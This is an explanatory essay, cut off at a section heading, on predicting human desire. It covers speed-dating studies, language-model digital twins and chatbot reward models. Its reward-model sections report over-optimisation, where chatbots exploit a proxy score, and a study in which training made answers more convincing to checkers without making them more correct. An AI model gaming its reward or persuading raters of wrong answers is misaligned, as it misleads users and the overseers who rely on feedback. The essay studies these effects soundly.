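Anyone could guess that the dieter would rather have cake than a raw turnip, even without knowing anything about her. The wants that set her apart from other people are harder to predict. Romantic desire may be the hardest case, because it is usually for one particular person. Dating companies nevertheless claim to predict it. They ask customers about their personalities, values and ideal partners, and promise to introduce them to someone they will click with.

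### Speed-dating

*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Joel, Eastwick and Finkel, 2017) tested this idea on 350 single undergraduates at events in 2005 and 2007. The students first filled in a questionnaire on more than 100 traits and preferences, including their personality, how attractive they thought they were and what they wanted in a partner. A week or two later, each had about twelve four-minute dates with students of the opposite sex. After each date, they rated how much they liked the other person, how sexually attracted they were, and how likely they were to say yes to that person.

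Each rating combines the rater's choosiness, the popularity of the person rated, and the rater's particular desire for that person. Suppose the average rating at an event is 5. The dieter gives her dates 4 on average, so she is 1 point choosier than average. Women give a man called Tom 6 on average, so he is 1 point more popular than average. From these facts alone, she should give Tom 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, but she gives him 8. The extra 3 points are her desire for Tom in particular.

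Desire for a particular person accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings, the largest share. How much others desired a person accounted for about a quarter, and how much a person desired others accounted for about an eighth. The rest was measurement error. Dating companies sell predictions of desire for a particular person, since their customers can find out who is popular without a questionnaire.

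Joel and colleagues tried to predict each part with random forests, which build thousands of decision trees from random portions of the data and average their predictions. This method can find combinations that nobody thought to look for, such as outgoing men appealing mainly to women with low self-esteem. The table shows how much of the variation the models explained. A negative figure means that a model did worse than predicting the average for every pair.

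| | From questionnaires before the dates | From ratings made after the dates |
|---|---|---|
| How much a person desires others | 5 to 18% | 72 to 83% |
| How much others desire a person | 18 to 27% | 92 to 94% |
| Desire for one person in particular | −5 to 1% | 16 to 29% |

The questionnaires contained useful information. People who called themselves attractive tended to attract others, and choosy people seemed to know they were choosy. But the models could not predict which of twelve dates a particular person would especially like. When Joel and colleagues trained the models on the 2005 students and applied them to the 2007 students, the predictions for particular pairs barely correlated with what happened (−0.06 for men's desire and 0.02 for women's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Joel said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to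 Predict Before People Meet* that she had expected more than 100 predictors to explain at least some of what happened between pairs.

### Whether the data or the desire is at fault

The method probably did not cause this failure. Joel and colleagues created artificial speed-dates in which attraction depended on combinations of traits and preferences, and random forests found the combinations. The ratings that students made after their real dates also predicted some of their desire for particular people. This result is less impressive because the best predictor was how much chemistry a student had felt, which is close to desire itself.

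Joel and colleagues consider several other explanations. Researchers may not yet know which questions to ask. Attraction may depend on a great many tiny effects, as some inherited traits do, so that only a study of many thousands of people could detect them. Or desire for a particular person may depend on what happens when two people meet. They think this last explanation may be more likely, and compare desire to an earthquake rather than a chemical reaction that reliably follows from mixing the right ingredients. Their students were also nearly all the same age. Some matches would be easy to predict in a group with a wider range of ages, since 20-year-olds mostly prefer one another to 40-year-olds.

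There is now some evidence that people's stated ideals predict, very weakly, how they rate actual partners. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries about their ideal partners and about people they knew. A partner who matched someone's ideals one standard deviation better than usual got a rating about 0.19 standard deviations higher. Allowing for ideals that nearly everyone shares reduced this to 0.11. For single traits, such as attractiveness, the average was 0.04. The effects were about the same size for people who had stated their ideals before their relationship began, so people were not just describing the partner they already had.

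People were also partly wrong about their own preferences. Men, and especially women, said attractiveness mattered less to them than it did. Women overestimated how much they cared about earning potential, and men underestimated it. A dating company that relied on its customers' stated preferences would therefore have a little accurate information about what they want and some that is misleading.

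Four minutes may be too short for compatibility to show. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, followed 208 single first-year students for seven months. Every three weeks, the students named the two people they were most interested in and rated everyone they had named so far, 1,065 people in total. On average, their interest in someone dropped by nearly a point on a seven-point scale within three weeks of naming that person.

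The students' own traits, on 159 measures, explained about 7 per cent of the variation in their initial and peak interest in the other person. Their impressions of that person explained about 31 per cent. Adding the traits to the impressions raised this by about 3 points, which could have been chance. If certain kinds of people fell for certain other kinds, the combination should have predicted interest clearly better. For all 14 traits, students who said they wanted the trait in a partner were no keener on people they thought had it. No model could predict whether someone's interest would grow or fade. The people the students named did not fill in questionnaires, so the study could not test whether their answers would have improved the predictions.

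Established couples show a similar pattern. Großmann, Hottung and Krohn-Grimberghe (2019), in *Machine learning meets partner matching*, used people's answers to personality questions to predict 37 per cent of the variation in relationship quality four years later. The predictive power came mostly from each person's own personality. The partner's personality, and how similar the two were, added nothing.

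Despite these results, there is evidence that a desire for one person in particular is more than a passing mood, which would give a machine something to model. *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating* splits the ratings from three speed-dating studies in the same way as Joel and colleagues did, and compares them with what people reported afterwards. How much someone especially liked one date after a few minutes helped to predict later interest and whether the two went out, as did the date's general popularity.

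Measurements taken during a meeting also seem to contain information that questionnaires lack. According to *Bio-behavioral synchrony is a potential mechanism for mate selection in humans*, physical appearance explained about 25 per cent of the differences in couples' mutual interest. Adding how closely their movements and the electrical activity of their skin were synchronized raised this to 56 per cent. Hedrih (2025), in *Researchers predict romantic attraction using brain signals and AI*, describes a small Israeli study that used brain signals to predict attraction and rejection in a simulated dating app. The predictions were more accurate for picky people. Both methods detect a desire as it forms, so a dating company could not use them to decide whom to introduce.

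Another possibility is to simulate the meeting. Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, had language models play two speed-daters from their profiles, and another model rate how the conversation went. Given one pair who had matched in real life and one who had not, the system gave the real match a higher score about 60 per cent of the time. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did so 61 per cent of the time with the same information. Shang and colleagues write that their approach beats the simpler methods, which is true on another of their measures, by 0.67 to 0.66. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the system's matches approach the best possible ones as the simulated people come to behave more like the real ones, but getting them to do so is the hard part. A system could also do somewhat better than chance by recognising who is popular.

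On this evidence, at least some of what draws one person to another probably does not exist until they meet. Failing to predict it in advance is therefore only weak evidence that machines cannot model desire, just as nobody could be sure what the dieter would conclude about her cake before she had reflected on it. The failure is much stronger evidence against the claim that someone's questionnaire answers already contain what they want.

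### Digital twins

The models in the speed-dating studies could predict only what researchers had trained them to predict. A digital twin is a language model that has a particular person's data in its instructions, and it can answer any question as that person might. A developer could give it the dieter's answers to hundreds of questions and then ask whether she would like a bakery voucher for her birthday.

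*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) summarises two of the encouraging early results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions, a public collection called Twin-2K-500. Those twins were 72 per cent accurate on held-back questions, for a relative accuracy of 88 per cent.

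Relative accuracy is a twin's accuracy divided by test–retest accuracy, which is how closely people match their own earlier answers. The figures for Twin-2K-500 imply that people matched themselves about 82 per cent of the time, since 72 ÷ 82 is about 0.88. The ratio can mislead, although it seems fair to judge a twin against how well people predict themselves. The dieter who gives her usual answer nine times in ten also matches her own earlier answer 82 per cent of the time, so a forecaster who always predicts her usual answer has a relative accuracy of about 110 per cent (90 ÷ 82). Scores can therefore exceed 100, and a score in the eighties doesn't show that the twin has learned anything about her in particular.

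Peng and colleagues, based mainly at Columbia University, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back to find out how much the twins had learned about individuals. In 19 new preregistered studies, 1,784 people answered questions on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Twins built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. Peng and colleagues then gave the model less information, or none, and compared the results.

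They measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin ÷ range of the scale)

If the dieter answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated, for each question, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins who do too.

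| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the person had answered | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and politics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629 because answers on a short scale are rarely very far apart. The twins scored 0.119 higher, but the model gained 0.105 of that without any information about the person. If people were as consistent on these questions as on the earlier ones, relative accuracy would be about 90 per cent for a model with no personal data, 91 per cent for the full twins and 77 per cent for random answers.

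A system can be accurate and still miss the differences between people. Suppose that three dieters rate how much they want cake tonight on a scale from 1 to 7, and three systems try to predict their ratings.

| | Ann | Beth | Carol | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| System that always predicts 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0 |
| System that is always 1 too high | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 |
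| System that gets the order backwards | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.78 | −1 |

The most accurate system predicts 4 for every dieter. The system that ranks them perfectly is less accurate, and even the one that reverses their order scores 0.78. (Correlation is undefined for a system that gives everyone the same answer, and Peng and colleagues count it as 0.) Someone deciding how much cake to buy might reasonably choose the most accurate system, but they would need one of the others to decide who would most enjoy the last slice.

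A correlation of 0.2 means the twins rank people modestly better than chance. If two people answer a question differently, and answers follow a bell curve, their twins' answers will be in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation for their interview-based twins, but they calculated it across questions for each person. That correlation can be high just because most people rate the same things highly, so it shows less about whether a twin resembles its own human more than it resembles other people.

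Twins may do badly because the model makes poor use of people's data or because the data are not very informative. To separate these explanations, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional machine learning program, on other participants' real answers to each question. Even with 650 people's answers to train on, its correlation stayed below 0.29. A person's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 about personality, evidently don't contain much of the information needed to predict their answer to a new one. Part of the remaining variation presumably comes from people answering inconsistently. Without any answers to the new question, the twins matched the correlation of an XGBoost program trained on about 180 people's answers to it. In accuracy, they matched only a program trained on about 75.

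### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes, using analyses they had not planned in advance. They describe five distortions, each of which would affect a model of desire, and don't claim that the list is complete.

- The twins varied too little. Their answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to what the model answered without personal data than to what their humans answered. The twin of a dieter with an unusual craving would tend to have a common one.
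- The twins relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still to those of twins that had only basic facts such as age and income. Two women of the same age and income would tend to get similar predictions, even if one of them hated sweet things.
- They were more accurate for some groups, including people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. A company that tested such a system on well-paid graduates would overestimate how well it understood everyone else's wants.
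- They leaned towards certain opinions. Compared with their humans, they trusted other people more, objected less to algorithms in hiring and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. They also seemed to prefer answers that sound respectable, so the dieter's twin might play down how much cake she wants.
- They were too rational and too knowledgeable. They tended to get factual questions right when their humans did not. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when someone adds a clearly worse version of it.

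The last of these matters a lot for desire because a model of the dieter has to represent her mistakes. A twin that had the calorie count of every slice and acted on it would order the apple. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it would combine her wants with someone else's planner.

One exception suggests that twins sometimes repeat a known result instead of working out an answer. People tend to stick with the option they already have, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, probably because the model's training text included descriptions of the classic result.

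### Newer models and better data

Newer models have not yet solved these problems. Peng and colleagues also built twins on GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. The best correlation from any combination was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with a setting that makes its answers less random.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested a different group of models on the Twin-2K-500 data. Accuracy over 17 tasks ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, close to the original result. Most correlations for single questions were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks chance could explain them. The models tended to guess too high for people who gave low answers and too low for people who gave high ones, as happens when predictions cluster near the middle.

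Zhang and Ma checked whether the twins shared 16 effects of bias and context that the real participants had shown. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of them, and the other models reproduced between 5 and 7. Gemma-4-31B, another recent model, reproduced the fewest. People who see a misleading number before being asked how many African countries there are tend to give an answer closer to that number, but one model's twins gave the correct answer, 54, more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In a scenario about vaccination, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the twins of five models refused it only 0.2 to 9.4 per cent of the time.

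The twins predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire best when they received everything known about a person, and nearly as well when they received only closely related answers. Twins that had only basic facts such as age did worse. However, predicting an answer from similar ones is much easier than predicting a new kind of choice. Zhang and Ma also tried to correct the twins' errors using real answers from a quarter or half of the participants. This largely removed the errors in the average scores but did little to help predict who would give which answer to a particular question.

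They also used a survey that had followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed nearly everyone's circumstances. They gave some twins the date, some a description of the state of the pandemic, and some information about recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but their predictions did not consistently improve. People's answers may not have changed enough for the information to matter. But if the dieter lost her job in the spring, a model that was given this fact and made the same predictions as before would be little help in judging whether she still wanted the expensive cake.

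## Tests of the preference models used to train AI systems

The reward models that developers use to train chatbots have a simpler task than digital twins, because they only have to predict which of two answers people in general would prefer. But they affect far more people, because everyone who uses a chatbot gets the result of its training.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from choices between two answers to the same question. Suppose the dieter asks a chatbot how to stop eating cake at nine every evening. The choice might be between an answer that tells her to brush her teeth straight after dinner and one that sets out a four-week plan. Developers collect thousands or millions of these choices from paid raters and ordinary users, and language models now make many of them too.

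Developers then turn the choices into scores, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that someone prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The preference model applies the Boltzmann formula to two options, so only the gap between their scores matters. If A scores two points higher than B, the model predicts an 88 per cent chance that a person will prefer A.

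The reward model itself is usually a language model with a different last step. It reads the question and an answer, and converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number instead of predicting the next word. For each comparison, the training program computes

log(1 + exp(r(rejected answer) − r(chosen answer)))

and adjusts the model to make the result smaller. If the chosen answer is two points ahead, the result is 0.13. If it is two points behind, the result is 2.13, so the program mainly corrects the comparisons that the model gets wrong.

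In an example from *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scored two answers about the function of mitochondria, giving 1.23 to a short, correct one and −0.92 to a long, wrong one. By the formula, about 90 per cent of people would prefer the short answer. But we can't tell from the scores whether the model rewarded correctness, brevity or both.

Developers can use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several answers, perhaps 16, and the user sees the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the scores serve as rewards, and developers usually also penalize the chatbot for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

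### What a single score leaves out

If 60 per cent of people always prefer short answers and 40 per cent always prefer long ones, a reward model fitted to their choices would score short answers higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. It would learn the same gap if everyone slightly preferred short answers and chose rather carelessly, because its formula treats all disagreement as noise.

If 60 per cent of people want short answers and 40 per cent want long ones, a system that maximises this score always answers briefly, so 40 per cent never get the answers they want. If the system cannot tell people apart, it can do no better. Giving short answers 60 per cent of the time and long ones 40 per cent of the time would suit only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of people. A system that asked people which they wanted could suit everyone, but the two scores would not lead it to ask.

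The penalty for drifting from a chatbot's original behaviour makes little difference unless it is heavy. In theory, the best compromise between a high score and a low penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score ÷ λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a chatbot originally writes short answers half the time, and the preference model scores them about 0.4 points higher than long ones. If λ is 1, the chatbot will end up writing short answers 60 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.05, the weight used to train chatbots in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), it will write them more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

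The gap also doesn't measure how much anyone cares. The people who like short answers might barely mind long ones, while those who want long answers might be beginners who can't follow anything shorter. The gap would still be 0.41.

Another problem can arise even when each rater has a clear and consistent ranking. Suppose the chatbot could also offer the dieter a few sympathetic words, and three raters rank the answers as follows.

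| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Tip | Plan | Sympathy |
| Beth | Plan | Sympathy | Tip |
| Carol | Sympathy | Tip | Plan |

Two of the three prefer the tip to the plan, two prefer the plan to sympathy, and two prefer sympathy to the tip. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give each answer as many expected wins as it actually had. Each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so all three scores are equal. The formula then predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority.

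The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century. A language model that reads both answers and picks the better one could reproduce the cycle, but it would not identify a best answer to train towards. Cycles arise only with a particular mixture of preferences, so the 60–40 problem is probably much more common.

### Benchmarks with checkable answers

Researchers assess reward models in three main ways. They can check how often the model gives the higher score to the answer a person chose, using choices they held back from training. They can use benchmarks where one answer is better for a reason they can check. Or they can train a chatbot with the reward model and test the chatbot, which is the most direct method but also the most expensive.

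The first widely used benchmark was RewardBench, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues published in 2024. Each item has a question with a better and a worse answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Reward models soon scored above 90 per cent. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently do better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 derived from the same model or had very similar training data.

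Malik and colleagues, who include Lambert, designed RewardBench 2 to be harder. It has 1,865 questions, about 70 per cent of them from real conversations that nobody had published. For most questions the reward model must give the highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The questions cover six areas:

- factual accuracy
- precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u"
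- maths
- safety, which includes complying with or refusing risky requests appropriately
- focus, which means answering the question the person asked
- ties, in which several answers are equally good

To test ties, where several answers are equally correct, one question asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between two correct ones, such as red and green.

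Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, partly because they had to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. A reward model called INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1 on RewardBench, so its odds of preferring the better answer were about 19.4 to 1. Extending the Bradley–Terry formula to four answers with the same odds gives an expected score of 19.4 ÷ (19.4 + 3), or 87 per cent. The model scored 76.5 on RewardBench 2, which suggests that harder questions account for about ten of the 19 points it lost.

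The table shows scores that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025. The last column comes from a different benchmark, which measures agreement with real people's choices between two answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | People's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | about 25 | 50 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 |
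| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.8 | 86.5 | 79.8 |

The model in the bottom row had the best scores on all three tests. On RewardBench 2 it scored 99.2 per cent for focus and 97.3 for safety, but only 67.8 for precise instructions. A one-line program can check an instruction such as whether an answer contains the letter u, so the complexity of people's wants doesn't explain the low score.

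Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in use. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers that the same chatbot gave to questions in maths, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers.

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with 17 different reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The average started at 54.1, and every decent reward model with a benchmark score between 49.8 and 68.5 raised it to roughly 60. Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores hardly helped, apparently because they and the chatbot came from different language models. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe for a high-scoring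 reward model instead of using the model itself.

### Agreement with real users

Arena runs a website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Arena, tested two reward models on votes that had a clear winner. One was Arena's own model, trained on more than five million comparisons, and the other was the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from the table above.

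| Type of question | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Maths | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert subjects | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The public model scored 93.7 on RewardBench but predicted only six in ten votes on everyday questions, where guessing would get five right. The samples were fairly small (120 pairs for maths, 376 for everyday questions), but a gap of more than 30 points is too large to be due to chance.

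Li and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 18 language models by their answers to everyday questions. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25. Developers might therefore get quite different chatbots depending on which reward model they used for training, although both are supposed to represent what people prefer.

### How much of the error is disagreement

Even a perfect reward model would sometimes fail to predict a vote, because people disagree. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters who helped train InstructGPT agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If Arena's users agree about as often, we can estimate how much of a reward model's remaining error comes from disagreement among users.

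Suppose first that the same share of people, p, prefers the more popular answer in every pair. Two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.73 when p is 0.84. With that value of p, a perfect reward model would predict 84 per cent of votes correctly. Arena's model got 25.8 per cent of the everyday votes wrong, and disagreement between people would explain 16 of those percentage points, or about three fifths.

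If people instead agree completely about 46 per cent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, two people still agree 73 per cent of the time (0.46 + 0.54 ÷ 2). But even the best possible model would then predict only 73 per cent of votes, so Arena's model would have reached the limit and disagreement would explain all of its errors. Disagreement could therefore explain from about 60 to 100 per cent of the errors, and this estimate relies on different raters judging different questions. Arena's model predicted more maths votes correctly than either calculation allows, so people presumably agree more often about maths. Showing the same pairs to several Arena users would give a much better estimate.

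Some disagreement comes from carelessness, but some comes from differences in what people want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, an earlier survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. But people meant different things by truth: some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side so that they could judge for themselves, and some wanted facts that others might find unpopular.

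People disagreed openly about other things. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. One wanted "a false compassion", knowing that the AI had no feelings, while others found humanlike AI creepy. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned guardrails, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected, often because they saw them as censorship. Many people also wanted the AI to behave differently in different circumstances, for instance to sound human only when asked. A comparison of two answers doesn't record such conditions or the reason for a choice.

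People wrote about 40 words each, so these figures show what came to mind, and someone who didn't mention politeness may still want it. The categories were also a matter of judgement. When a second researcher coded a tenth of the replies, the two coders' agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that chatbots still make things up because current methods fail to identify what people want. A simpler explanation is that developers know people want the truth but cannot yet make chatbots reliable.

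The methods that improve reward models can also remove disagreement from the data. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. In the last stage they kept a comparison only if it matched a reward model trained on choices that people had carefully checked, and also matched either their best current reward model or a panel of language models. They also reversed some of the discarded choices and trained on the result, which raised the scores. Reversing a choice makes sense when a rater preferred a wrong answer about mitochondria. But when raters choose between a brief and a sympathetic reply to the dieter, the same process may reverse an unusual taste as if it were a mistake.

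One alternative is to learn several sets of preferences instead of an average. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into groups that weigh the same values differently, and learn a separate policy for each group. They assume that people nearly agree about what each value means, but PRISM respondents did not agree that closely about truth. They also tested the method only in simulated environments.

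### Predicting one user's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell what a particular person wants from an answer. The benchmark uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that met these criteria and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds fairly high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but for meeting the personal criteria they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

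Given only the question and the two answers, the best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 72 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. When it also received the user's criteria, it was right 98 to 99 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models can apply a person's criteria when given them but can't infer them. The near-perfect score is not very surprising, since the same model had written the answers to fit those criteria.

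The scores above 50 per cent don't necessarily show that the models captured anything about individuals' preferences. Some personal criteria describe what most people would want, and the answers that met the criteria also got slightly higher marks for general quality. If the dieter asks how to tell a friend that she doesn't want dessert, almost anyone would prefer advice about the friendship to a list of calories.

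Ma and colleagues also gave general reward models some of each user's earlier questions, which made their predictions less accurate. When a separate program was trained to turn this history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its original level and often exceeded it. So a person's history contains some information about what she wants, as it did for the digital twins, but the reward models could not use it directly.

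### Desire, quick approval or correctness

Benchmarks with checkable answers mostly measure whether a reward model can identify good work. Most people want correct answers, but a model can identify them without having learned that people want them. Malik and colleagues found that small reward models built from the language model Qwen 2.5 did better on maths questions than models ten times their size built from other language models. This was probably because Qwen 2.5 is good at maths, rather than because the small models had learned more about people.

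Held-out choices are closer to what people want, but they record which answer looked better when someone read it, and raters can easily mistake a polished answer for a good one. On a benchmark that varies style separately from substance, an earlier Skywork reward model was right 88.9 per cent of the time when the better answer had the more impressive style, but only 42.1 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, when the worse answer had it. The best of the newer Skywork models was right 93.5 per cent of the time when the worse answer had the more impressive style, so better data can largely remove this bias.

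Liu and colleagues also measured how much careful checking helps. The same people checked three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What the people checking the comparisons had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what a good answer would need | 1.1 |
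| Also search engines, other AI tools and a detailed protocol | 3.2 |

Many of these benchmarks reward correctness, so they favour people who looked things up. But many of the raters whose choices train chatbots work in something like the first condition. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed one possible result by giving people three to ten minutes to check a language model's answers. After the model had ordinary training on human feedback, its answers convinced these people more often but were not correct more often.

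Huo and colleagues tested which qualities reward models represent internally. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state that produces the score to predict whether an answer was, for instance, correct or harmful. Its predictions of correctness were right 65 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the reward model. They conclude that reward models often struggle to capture several qualities at once. Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Accuracy on complexity was exactly 90.9 per cent for several quite different reward models, perhaps because the classifier always gave the more common label. Even if a quality is present in the internal state, the score may not depend on it.

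None of these tests changes the person's circumstances, so none can separate modelling a desire from simulating it. On a Sunday afternoon the dieter might prefer the four-week plan, and at nine in the evening she might prefer the tip about brushing her teeth. After a month she might decide that both were useless and that she should have rung a friend. An Arena vote records only one of these judgements. To test for modelling, researchers would need to ask the same people again later, or when they were hungry, and check whether the reward model predicted how their choices changed.

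### Optimising too hard

Training itself exposes a reward model to new conditions, because it pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike any that the raters compared. Suppose the reward model learned from the comparisons that people slightly prefer short answers, but the raters never compared a short answer with a one-word answer. A chatbot trained to maximise the score may end up replying to the dieter with "Don't", which the reward model would score highly but she would find useless.

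Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored those answers with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but then the large model's score levelled off and fell while the small model's score kept rising.

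For best-of-N sampling, a simple formula fitted the true score:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original ones, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true score is 1.6 at a distance of 2 and peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5. It falls back to 1.6 at a distance of 8, and at 10 the whole gain is gone. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

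Later results suggest that the problem persists with real reward models. Ma and colleagues used six of them to improve the answers of a small chatbot, then had a language model score from 0 to 1 how well each answer met the user's personal criteria. The original chatbot averaged 0.14.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best of 16 answers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
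| InternLM2 7B | 71% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 69% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 67% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 67% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2 20B | 66% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Choosing the best of 16 answers is a mild form of optimisation, and it helped with every reward model in all three subjects. Reinforcement learning optimises more strongly, and Ma and colleagues did not penalise the chatbot for drifting from its starting point. It left the chatbot worse than it started in seven of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject. With InternLM2 20B, the score for questions about the arts fell from 0.123 to 0.007. These declines are consistent with over-optimisation, but the chatbot had only half a billion parameters, and unstable training could also have caused them.

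The table also shows that accuracy on comparisons can be a poor guide to results after training. InternLM2 1.8B was barely better than guessing on the benchmark, yet it produced the second-best chatbot. Across the six models, the benchmark ranking and the ranking by results had a correlation of only 0.37 (0.26 for best-of-16 sampling), although Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of results after training.

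Developers can limit the damage by penalising drift or stopping training early. Malik and colleagues report the best version of each chatbot from any point in its training, which is sensible but hides any later decline. When answers can be checked, developers increasingly replace the reward model with a rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. Liu and colleagues point out that such rules often can't capture complicated preferences. For example, no test can determine whether a reply to the dieter was kind enough.

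### Whether a useful proxy is enough

Developers could accept all these results and reply that they never needed a model of desire. A thermostat can keep a room comfortable without representing comfort, because most people like similar temperatures and anyone who is cold can turn it up. Similarly, most people want answers that are true, relevant and easy to read. A reward model that recognises such answers will improve a chatbot, and a user who wanted something different can ask again.

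Good evidence supports this defence. Preference training raised the score of Malik and colleagues' chatbot from 54.1 to about 60. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, two reward models that had no information about the users more than doubled the chatbot's score on the users' personal criteria. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, along with the philosophical critics of preferences, want richer information about what people value, but nobody has yet shown that a chatbot trained on it would serve people better.

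The defence works, though, only if developers stop optimising before the proxy diverges from the real goal, which requires another way of measuring that goal. Users also have to notice when an answer isn't what they wanted. If the dieter wants a plan and the chatbot tells her to brush her teeth, she can object. But if it assures her that a slice of cake every evening won't affect her weight, she may happily mark the answer as helpful and have no reason to ask again.

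## Observations of recommendation systems and chatbots in use

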